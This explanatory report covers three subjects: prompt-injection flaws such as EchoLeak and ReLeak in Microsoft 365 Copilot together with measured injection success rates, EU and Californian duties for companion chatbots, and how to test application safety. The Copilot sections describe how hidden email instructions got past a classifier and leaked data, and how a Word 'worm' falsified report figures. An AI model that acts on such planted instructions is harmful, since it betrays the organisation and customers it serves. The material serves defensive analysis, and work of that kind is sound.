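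The researchers got past four protections in Copilot. A classifier looked for injected instructions, Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, and the web page restricted where the browser could load images from. Copilot also normally cited its sources, which might have drawn attention to a strange email. As far as the researchers knew, no administrator setting would have stopped the attack, so a company could have avoided the risk only by not using Copilot.

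Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), and Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) dates the fix to May. Microsoft's own entry in GCVE, a public database of security flaws, tags it as a flaw that exists only in a hosted service. Microsoft could therefore fix it for everyone at once by repairing its own servers. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported that customers didn't have to do anything. If each company had run its own copy, some would probably have installed the update late or never. But for about four months before the fix, customers didn't know about the flaw and couldn't protect themselves from it.

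Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft can search its own records, so its statement deserves more weight than a customer's impression that nothing happened. Still, this kind of theft is hard to detect afterwards. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that when hidden instructions mislead an assistant, the log may show only a successful, authorised action.

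Aim sold protection against such attacks, so it had a reason to stress the danger. But Microsoft also rated the flaw as severe, at 9.3 out of 10. The US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

### Copilot's later flaws

Researchers had found a similar weakness in Copilot in February 2024. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how an email could make Copilot collect private information and put it in a link, though the user had to click the link. Microsoft fixed this weakness in July 2024. In June 2026, another company disclosed SearchLeak, which also needed one click and exposed emails, security codes and files (Expert Insights, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes*).

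On 3 December 2026, the team that disclosed EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more flaws under the name ReLeak. Like EchoLeak, each let an attacker extract data using an email the user had not opened. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and that the researchers know of no real attacks. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the team as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

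The repairs seem to have closed particular routes of attack without changing the basic design, in which one model reads both strangers' messages and the company's files. Other companies' assistants share this design. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's research agent that a hidden instruction in a Gmail message could trigger. The stolen data would have left from the provider's servers, so a company that monitored only its employees' computers could have missed the theft.

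### Why a filter for dangerous content misses the problem

A jailbreak usually involves a request or answer containing something dangerous that a filter can look for, but in the kind of injection behind EchoLeak, the user is honest and someone else wrote the instruction.

If the pool shop's accountant writes "Please send last month's invoices to this address," the assistant should probably obey, but obeying the same request from a stranger would hand over customers' data. A classifier for weapons or malware wouldn't flag the request in either case. Telling the two apart requires knowing who wrote the request and whether that person may see the invoices, and usually only the shop has both pieces of information.

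Classifiers trained to detect injections have a better chance, but business email is full of legitimate instructions. The researchers got past Microsoft's classifier by wording their email as if it were meant for the employee. A filter strict enough to stop every such message would also stop a lot of ordinary mail. Ravia thinks detection is difficult but not impossible.

Ravia calls the underlying fault a "scope violation", because text from outside the organisation caused the model to use data from inside it. Security engineers try to prevent this with the principle of least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task requires. The attacker who sent the email had no permission to open the company's files, but Copilot did, and the attacker could exploit that by getting Copilot to follow the instructions in the email.

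### How often hidden instructions work

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most detailed recent figures. Anthropic tested the model with and without its injection probes, which inspect material such as web pages and files before the model acts on it. For the browser test, Anthropic turned on "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that can block risky actions.

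| Setting | Attack budget | Successful attempts without safeguards | With safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 without, 18 with |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 without, 36 with |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 without, 2 with |
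| Web browsing | 10 attempts in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 0% | 10 without, 0 with |

In the coding tests, the probes prevented more than three-quarters of the stronger attacker's successes. But given 200 attempts at each, that attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Gray Swan, the security firm that built the automated attackers, trained them on the same scenarios it used in the test. Real attackers rarely know their target so well, and repeated attempts may get them noticed, so Anthropic treats the result as a stress test.

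In the coding tests, Anthropic's hacking classifier often wrongly flagged the test traffic as misuse and passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Without probes, all of the stronger attacker's successes came from answers by Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests and never followed the hidden instructions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifier may have diverted the most aggressive attacks and left Fable 5.1 with easier ones. Still, the classifier seems to have increased exposure to hidden instructions. A developer's tests of the fallback model should therefore cover injections too. If the application handles very sensitive data, it may be safer to let a blocked request fail than to pass it to another model.

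Gray Swan also runs a benchmark of about 1,800 attacks from public contests, which allows a rough comparison between companies. Attackers given 15 attempts per scenario had a 1.0% chance of at least one success against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash and between 24% and 53% against most other companies' models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a nearly identical set of attacks. However, Anthropic's models ran without the injection probes, while OpenAI's figure for Astra includes its safeguards. OpenAI gives no figure for Astra without them, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the safeguards lower the rate.

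Results on a fixed set of attacks also go out of date. The Decoder suggested that Claude Opus 5 may have solved injection in web browsers, since no attack worked in 129 scenarios. It also reported that attacks on the model in Gray Swan's benchmark had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts. In Anthropic's September results, that rate was 4.8%. The benchmark had gained 670 attacks and nine scenarios by then, which probably explains most of the increase. The stronger coding attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 91% of attempts without probes and 18% with them.

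Models have improved much in some settings. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, attackers who had 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical setting succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios. If Anthropic used the same 14 scenarios in September, the number in which attackers succeeded fell to two in seven months.

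Even a very low success rate can matter because attackers can easily send email to many targets. If a hidden instruction works once in 1,000 attempts and an attacker sends it to 1,000 companies with similar assistants, it will succeed once on average. Each company would see only the attempt sent to it, though a provider might notice the pattern.

### What developers get through the API

Anthropic runs injection probes in many of its own products, and Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work, always has them on. Developers who use the API get less built-in protection. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* tells them to screen material from outside sources themselves, for example by having a small, cheap model check each email before the main model reads it. The exception is Anthropic's computer use tool, which lets Claude operate a computer through screenshots. Anthropic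 adds classifiers that look for injections and, when they flag one, make Claude ask the user before it acts.

An email assistant built on the API therefore has protection closer to the "without safeguards" column in the table, unless the developer adds a screen. If the shop receives 200 emails a day, the screen adds 200 model calls, a short delay for each message and some false alarms. The screen might also miss a message like the one in EchoLeak, which looked like an ordinary request to a colleague.

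The risk also depends on how the developer passes email to the model. Anthropic trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions in tool results, such as those from a mailbox search. If the shop pastes the email into its own instructions, Claude may treat a stranger's text as the shop's. Azure's document filter similarly misses unmarked text.

OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use outside the company for misaligned behaviour, which may catch some assistants that have started following an attacker's instructions. The developer still has to build rules into the application about who may receive which data.

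### An email assistant with three permissions

Suppose the pool shop gives its staff an assistant that can read incoming mail, search the whole mailbox and send messages. The mailbox contains names, addresses and orders for 5,000 customers. These permissions create what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out.

An attacker posing as a supplier sends the shop a message containing a hidden instruction to collect customer details and send them back. We assume that the model always obeys, to isolate the effect of permissions.

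| What the shop changes | Worst the hidden instruction can do | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Send out the details of all 5,000 customers | None |
| Removes sending, so the assistant only writes drafts | Produce a misleading summary or draft | Staff send every message themselves |
| Removes search | Send out the current conversation, or send false messages in the shop's name | The assistant can't look up earlier orders or promises |
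| Stops it reading mail from outside | Nothing, because the attacker's text never reaches the model | The assistant can't help with customers' messages |
| Keeps all three, but staff must approve each message | Send out customer details if somebody approves the message | Staff check every message |

Removing the assistant's permission to send messages protects the data only if the data can't leave another way. In EchoLeak, Copilot didn't have to send an email, because displaying its answer could be enough to pass data to the attacker. The shop would also have to block images from outside websites in the assistant's answers and prevent the assistant from opening web addresses. Staff would still need to read each draft before sending it, because it might contain another customer's details.

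Some restrictions sound safe but add little protection. If the shop allows the assistant to reply only to people who have written to it, the attacker still gets a reply, because the attacker wrote the email. A list of approved recipients is safer, but it would prevent the assistant from replying to most new customers.

A better compromise might be to limit the search. When the assistant handles a customer's email, the shop's software could let it find only that customer's earlier messages and orders. The attacker would then get back little more than their own correspondence. The assistant could no longer check a supplier's message for a delivery date, so staff would have to answer those questions. The shop would also need to verify the sender, since people can forge email addresses.

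Requiring approval keeps more of the assistant's usefulness, but it depends on people paying attention. If the assistant writes 60 messages a day and each check takes 15 seconds, staff spend 15 minutes a day on approvals. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming assistant, approved about 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably legitimate, so the percentage alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But Anthropic also found that people paid less attention as the requests piled up, and staff who approve dozens of messages a day may do the same.

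The shop could ask for approval only when a message contains information from outside the current conversation. That might mean five checks a day instead of 60. Each check should show the full text, any attachments and the real recipient, because staff can't judge a message if all they see is a question such as "Send reply?"

The shop's software should hold the message until somebody approves it. Instructing the model to ask first is weaker, because a model that obeys a stranger's hidden instructions may ignore that one. OpenAI tested such instructions to ask first in simulated workplaces, using ambiguous tasks that gave the models chances to make mistakes. The instructions cut the rate of unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Astra's rate of data leaks was 4.3% without the instructions and 4.5% with them. The results show that telling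 a model to ask for confirmation doesn't guarantee that it will, though the tests weren't mainly about hidden instructions.

Stricter limits can make an assistant more convenient. When Anthropic confined Claude Code to a restricted area of the user's computer, with no network access by default, permission requests fell by 84%. Users no longer had to approve each harmless step, because the software already prevented the most dangerous ones. Anthropic also notes that companies can give a database assistant to far more people if it can read records but not change them. An assistant that can look up the pool shop's orders but not alter them would still answer most questions about late parcels.

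Permissions are less effective when the attacker wants to mislead the user rather than steal data. *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Copilot change the figures in a report and copy the same instructions into the finished file. Microsoft had already tried two fixes. The pool shop's assistant could similarly tell staff, falsely, that a supplier has a new bank account, even if it can't send anything. Before paying, staff should call the supplier on a number they already have.

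## Who is responsible under the EU AI Act and California's companion chatbot law

A companion application is a chatbot that people talk to for company. Suppose a small firm sells one called Wren to adults and teenagers in France and California. Wren remembers earlier conversations, sends pictures and speaks. The firm could build it on a hosted model or on downloaded weights.

Either way, EU and Californian law place most duties towards Wren's users on the company that sells Wren. The company that makes the model has separate duties, mainly under EU law. The model maker's filters can help Wren's company with only a few of the tasks below.

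### Two kinds of provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act uses the word "provider" more broadly than the industry does. The Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model from an AI system, which is a finished product such as a chatbot. If Wren runs on OpenAI's model, OpenAI is the model's provider, and Wren's company is the system's provider because it markets Wren under its own name. A business that uses an AI system in its work is a deployer.

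The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that one company can be both a provider and a deployer. The pool shop would be a system provider if it built its own assistant and ran it under its own name. If it installed another company's finished chatbot unchanged, it would normally be only a deployer. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the Act.

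The European Commission's *Article 53*, as amended in July 2026, sets out four main duties for model providers. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

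The information for builders matters most to Wren's company. It must give builders a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and help them meet their own legal duties. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* reproduces the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it suits and the acceptable use policy. But Article 53 expressly requires evaluation results only in the documentation for regulators, and it lets model providers protect trade secrets. Wren's company may therefore have to find out for itself how the model responds to a lonely teenager after an hour of conversation.

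A developer who downloads weights may get even less information, because the Act exempts makers of free and open-source models from both documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. These makers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The exemption spares small research groups a lot of paperwork, but it can leave a developer with the least information when no provider is filtering anything.

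Wren's company has two main duties as a system provider. It must design Wren so that users learn at the start of their first conversation that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. It must also mark the pictures, sound and text Wren generates in a machine-readable way, so that software can identify them as artificial. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* advises reading the "obvious" exception narrowly, so the provider of a companion designed to sound human shouldn't rely on it.

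Deployers have to label deepfakes and some published text, and tell people when a system recognises their emotions. If Wren's company ran a feature that guessed users' moods from their voices, it would have to tell those users.

The Act also bans AI that manipulates people, or exploits vulnerabilities such as their age, in ways likely to cause serious harm. It doesn't specifically require a companion chatbot to have a plan for users who talk about suicide.

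National authorities enforce most of the rules for finished systems. The EU's AI Office supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company provides both the model and the system, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. ChatGPT and Wren could therefore run on the same model and have different regulators. Breaches of the transparency rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, though authorities can consider a small company's size.

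### Which duties apply in December 2026

The EU has postponed part of the Act, but not the parts that matter most to Wren. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It delays the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the law also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

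California's governor signed the state's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, in October 2025 and a second, SB 1119 (Adam's Law), in September 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties of model providers |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 243 |
| 2 August 2026 | EU duty to tell people they are talking to an AI; marking of generated content for new systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking for systems already on the EU market before August; the new EU bans |
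| 1 January 2027 | Adam's Law, including its age checks |
| 1 July 2027 | Most of the child-safety duties in Adam's Law; annual reports under SB 243 |
| 2 December 2027 | EU rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act |

If Wren recognised emotions from voices, the postponement would affect it, because Annex III lists emotion recognition. The company would have until December 2027 to meet the high-risk rules, but it would already have to tell users about the feature.

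### When changing a model makes the developer its provider

If Wren's company fine-tuned the model to give Wren a warmer personality, it would remain the provider of Wren but would not usually become the provider of the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company becomes the model's provider only if its modification takes more than one-third of the computing used to train the original.

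A developer often can't know how much computing was used to train the original model. For those cases, the Commission's 2025 guidelines set substitute thresholds of one-third of 10²³ arithmetic operations for general-purpose models and one-third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near either figure. A common estimate of training computing is

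6 × parameters × training tokens

If Wren's company trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of conversation, it would use about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. The lower threshold is about 3.3 × 10²², nearly 8,000 times as much. Even a company that crossed the threshold would have to document only its own changes to the model.

The rule protects small developers from having to document a model they didn't train. But the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of danger, since a little fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals. Slaughter and May, another law firm, describes the one-third figure as only indicative. The underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing a very capable model's refusals might qualify even if it took little computing, but a developer who looked only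 at the one-third figure would conclude that it didn't.

A developer can also become a model's provider without changing the model. This happens when the developer builds an open-weight model into a product for the EU market although the model's maker has explicitly excluded use in the EU. Wren's company should check the licence for such an exclusion before it downloads the weights.

### Who counts as an operator in California

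The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates the "operator", which it defines as anyone who offers people in California a platform for talking to companion chatbots. Wren's company clearly qualifies, and the definition doesn't depend on who made the model or where it runs.

OpenAI is in a different position when it only sells API access to Wren's company, because Wren's company offers the platform to the public. A court could conceivably read the definition more broadly. Injured users may also have claims against a model provider under other laws, such as negligence law.

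California's law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) concludes that this definition probably also covers some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what a system can do rather than what it is for. The law exempts bots used only for customer service, so it doesn't cover the pool shop's assistant. It also exempts some voice-controlled devices, but probably not a talking bear like FoloToy's if a child forms a bond with it.

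An operator may not let its chatbot talk to anyone unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the details on its website. The operator must also tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

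Until the end of 2026, operators also have duties towards users they know are minors. They must tell these users that the chatbot is an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct. These duties are easy to avoid, because an operator that never asks about age may not know which users are minors.

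From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year. The first reports should cover 2026, so Wren's company already needs to be counting its crisis referrals.

People injured because an operator broke the law can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. SB 243 doesn't define what counts as one violation. A teenager who had 30 long sessions without a break reminder could claim $30,000 if a court counted each missed reminder separately, but the minimum would be $1,000 if it counted the missing feature once.

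Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* describes a related California law. Since January 2026, a company sued over harm from an AI system it developed, modified or used can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

### What Adam's Law changes

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the law's text. A chatbot's operator will have to determine each user's age or treat every user as a child. By default, a child will be limited to one hour per session and two hours a day, with no push notifications and no memory of earlier conversations. The operator will also have to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child or discouraging the child from taking breaks.

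These duties depend on information a model provider can't see. A phone's operating system or app store will send Wren's company the user's age bracket, but the model receives only what the company passes on. For people who use Wren in a browser, Eichen and Leong expect the state to require methods such as facial age estimation. Under the proposed rules, asking users to state their age won't be enough.

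The law also requires a risk assessment before an operator releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. "Substantial modification" includes any update that materially changes the chatbot's performance, so moving Wren to a newer hosted model could well count.

Under the California law, when a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the operator can either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. If the operator knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable. These requirements are less strict than *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports, which is that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

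Adam's Law seems to leave a six-month gap in the rules for minors. It deletes SB 243's three rules for known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of their replacements don't apply until 1 July. Until then, neither law would expressly require break reminders or measures against sexual content for minors. The suicide protocol stays in force throughout, and Wren's company would be foolish to switch off working protections during the gap.

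### Wren on a hosted model and on downloaded weights

Moving Wren from a hosted model to downloaded weights changes the work its company has to do much more than it changes who is responsible for each duty.

| Duty | Who owes it | Hosted model: are the provider's filters enough? | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the model, have a copyright policy, publish a training summary (EU) | Model provider | Filters are irrelevant | The model's maker, which may be exempt from the documentation |
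| Say that Wren is an AI (EU and California) | Wren's company | No, Wren has to display or speak the notice | The same |
| Mark generated content (EU) | Wren's company | No, though the provider may offer a marking tool | Wren's company must find or build one |
| Keep illegal intimate images out of the product (EU) | Wren's company, and the model provider for its own products | They help, but Wren's company must test them | Wren's company needs its own filter |
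| Prevent suicide and self-harm content (California) | Wren's company | They can be part of the protocol | Wren's company needs its own filter |
| Refer users to a crisis service and publish the protocol (California) | Wren's company | No | The same |
| Remind known minors to take breaks (California, until the end of 2026) | Wren's company | No | The same |
| Take reasonable measures against sexual content for known minors (California, until the end of 2026) | Wren's company | Perhaps, if tests on Wren show that they work | Wren's company needs its own filter |
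| Warn that Wren may not suit some minors (California) | Wren's company | No | The same |
| Report crisis referrals (California, from July 2027) | Wren's company | No, Wren's company must count them | The same |
| Check ages (from January 2027), assess risks and limit sessions (from July 2027) (California) | Wren's company | No | The same |

Filters come closest to being enough for the suicide protocol. If a user writes, "Everyone would be better off without me," a filter may miss it because it doesn't mention suicide. If the filter does block the message, Wren's software receives an error, and a badly designed application would show a person in crisis only an error message. Wren's company has to catch the error and show a crisis line instead. It also needs its own way to recognise suicidal messages that the filter misses.

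The result would also depend on the provider, because Azure screens for self-harm by default, while Google and OpenAI mostly leave that to the developer. A protocol consisting only of the statement "our provider filters harmful content" could therefore refer to a filter that nobody had turned on.

The provider's tools could do most of the marking. If a hosted image model puts a hidden mark in every picture, Wren's company can use that mark, but it must check that the mark is still there after Wren crops or compresses the picture. With downloaded weights, anyone who runs the model may be able to turn the marking off, including an employee trying to make Wren faster.

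### What a contract can shift

A contract between Wren's company and its model provider can determine which of them ultimately pays for a claim, but it can't remove the duties Wren's company has under either law. The law firm Sidley advises companies to review their contracts because a provider and a deployer may each have duties for the same product.

The best-known promises from model providers cover copyright. In late 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to defend business customers against claims that the model's output infringed copyright. Such a promise, called an indemnity, would help if Wren recited a song lyric, but it wouldn't cover a lawsuit from a family whose child was never shown a crisis line.

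Commercial contracts often also include an indemnity from the customer, who must pay if its product gets the supplier sued. Wren's company should check its current contract for one, and for any cap on what the provider would owe. It should also read the usage policy closely. OpenAI said in late 2025 that its policy made developers responsible for keeping minors safe, so failing to protect a teenager could put Wren's company in breach of its contract as well as the law.

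### Laws aimed at the largest developers

California and New York also have laws for companies that build the most advanced models. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required "large developers" (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Both laws are mainly about catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Neither applies to Wren's company or requires a model provider to check how Wren talks to teenagers.

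### Should model providers owe more?

Wren's company is the only one in the chain that designs the screen, receives the age signal and can end a session after an hour. Users also know whose product they are using, so they know whom to sue.

Another advantage of putting duties on the application's seller is that the seller can't escape them by changing models. If the law had made only the model provider responsible for the suicide protocol, Wren's company could have switched to downloaded weights, leaving no provider to run the protocol.

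But a small company may lack the skills or money to do the job well, and users can recover little by suing a company that has already closed. Adam's Law requires independent child-safety audits by 2029, but it exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. Until then, the companies that sell small companions like Wren will mostly assess the products themselves. Model providers, like those behind the AI toys, are better equipped to do this testing.

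Making model providers fully liable for every companion chatbot could have bad effects too. Providers might ban these applications or block any mention of sadness, which would hurt people who use them sensibly. Providers may also be willing to accept some of the burden themselves. OpenAI supported Adam's Law, even though the law probably also applies to OpenAI as the operator of ChatGPT.

A more modest change would require model providers to give developers their test results on self-harm, minors and long conversations, and to announce significant changes to a model or its filters in advance. This would take little extra work, because the largest providers already run many such tests. Advance notice would be especially useful under Adam's Law, since Wren's company can't assess the risks of a new version before release if it learns of the change only after users have started talking to that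 version.

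## How to measure the risk of an application, and what the 2026 election test shows

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven AI services voters' questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The failure rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

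NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* reported in November that Anthropic thought some of Claude's safeguards might have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the web. The dispute is about which system the testers measured, and this matters as much to developers as to voters.

### Which Claude answered the questions

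Dewey Digital, the firm that ran the test, had collected 151,872 answers by 20 October. It took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked them about 63 close races. Gardner lists the services by product name but doesn't say which answers came through an API.

A person who opens claude.ai uses a finished application, in which Anthropic has added instructions, web search and its own notices to the model. A program that sends the same question through the API gets only the model, the caller's own setup and Anthropic's classifiers, which don't check voting deadlines.

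Search matters most here. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) points out that a model's training ends well before polling day, so current facts about a race have to come from web pages. Claude could search during at least part of the test. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) describes a firm that released invented polls from June. The seven services repeated the firm's figures in 869 answers, 147 of them from Claude, which could hardly have known such recent numbers without searching.

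Finished products can also show information that the model didn't generate. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes a partnership to display voting and registration details from the organisation Democracy Works when people ask ChatGPT about them. A developer who uses the same model through the API presumably doesn't get this display.

Testers ran into this problem in 2024 too. About 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and others tested five models through developer interfaces (APIs), and wrote in the Las Vegas Sun that APIs don't always give the same answers as the web chatbots. OpenAI had promised to direct voters to CanIVote.org, but Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that none of the GPT-4 answers mentioned the site. After the test, Anthropic announced a pop-up that would send some users of its Claude chatbot to TurboVote,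 a voting information site. The pop-up is part of the chat window, so an API test can't show whether it works.

If the web results in 2026 were comparable, the missing safeguards made little difference, and one in three is a reasonable estimate of what voters got. Otherwise, the figure is too high for voters but still useful to developers, because anyone who built a voting guide on the API with the testers' settings would have got the same unprotected answers. Anthropic's defence of its chatbot should therefore concern its business customers.

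A claim that two results are "comparable" should also say how far apart the true rates could be. Suppose the testers put 300 questions to Claude through the API and 50 on the web, and about a third of the answers were wrong in each case. With samples that small, the true error rates could differ by about 14 percentage points. The comparison would be much clearer if the testers asked the same questions on both, on the same day and with search on.

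### What counts as a wrong answer

Other tests in 2026 produced very different failure rates. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on one that also counted incomplete answers as failures. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) covers a study in which the company Forum AI also judged bias and the choice of sources.

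| Test | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good, October | A clear factual error, across all questions | 5.1% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October | A voting answer that could make someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a step | 5.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October | A voting answer that is outdated or wrong on a stated fact | 13.9% |
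| Study reported by Nix, September | A voting answer that is incomplete or outdated | Nearly a third |
| Forum AI, May | At least one factual error in an election answer | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, May | A fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

The tests used different questions and chatbots, so differences in definitions explain only part of the spread in results. For someone running a voting guide, the 5.9% figure is probably the most useful, because it counts answers that could make a person lose their vote. An outdated detail that doesn't affect what the voter does matters less.

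Refusals should be counted separately from wrong answers. In the same study, 32% of Spanish voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Suppose one chatbot answers all 100 questions and gets ten wrong, while another refuses 40 and gets nine of the other 60 wrong. The second chatbot makes fewer errors per question asked (9% against 10%) but more per answer given (15% against 10%), and it leaves 40 people without help.

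### A biology filter that was off for eleven months

A safeguard can be missing from one route to a model while it works on the others. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors' checks were too weak to keep out someone who wanted help with a weapon.

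The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging. The fault was hard to notice because a log with no flags looks the same whether users made no dangerous requests or the system wasn't checking for them.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the model's defences. Those 62 are reassuringly few, though the count leaves out anything Sonnet 5 missed. The disclosure concerns contractors rather than API customers, so it isn't evidence that a developer's requests went unchecked.

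It does show why a developer should test a filter on the route the application uses. On Azure, the pool shop could test the filter every morning with a sentence that Microsoft rates as medium violence, and raise an alarm if the sentence gets through. A separate program should run this check, so that a single wrong setting can't disable both the filter and the alarm.

### Four objects of testing

People often say they have tested "a model" when they have tested one of four different things.

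| Object | What it includes | What a result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare weights | The model and its safety training | Claims about what the model knows, how readily it refuses and what someone could do with a downloaded copy | The effect of filters, monitoring and search |
| Default endpoint | The model plus everything the seller leaves on | A comparison of sellers before the developer adds anything | The effect of the developer's instructions, filters and tools |
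| Configured endpoint | The endpoint with the developer's instructions, filter settings, tools and fallback | A choice between models or settings for one product | What users see and do, and how staff respond |
| Finished application | Everything the user meets, including the screen, memory, time limits and staff | An estimate of how often use of this product ends in harm | Which part caused a failure, and how another product would do |

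Outsiders need special access from the provider to test the bare weights of Claude or GPT-6 without the provider's safeguards, so published results of such tests come from the provider or from testers it has approved. Anyone can run these tests on an open-weight model, and people who download one may use the bare weights with nothing added.

Testing a finished application gives the most direct evidence of risk to its users, but its failures are the hardest to diagnose. If the shop's assistant invents a refund, the fault could be in the model, the shop's instructions or an outdated page in its database. The shop would have to test the configured endpoint with the correct refund policy to find out.

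A model's test results can differ substantially between an API endpoint and an application. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat interface. They ran every question five times, using nine benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics, social bias and excessive agreement with the user. Scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 on the API.

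Copying the chat product's settings into API requests didn't reliably close the gap. Wang and colleagues tried publicly circulated system prompts, different amounts of reasoning and different levels of randomness. Their result undermines any general assumption that a model performs worse through its API, but it doesn't settle the dispute over election answers because they disabled search where they could.

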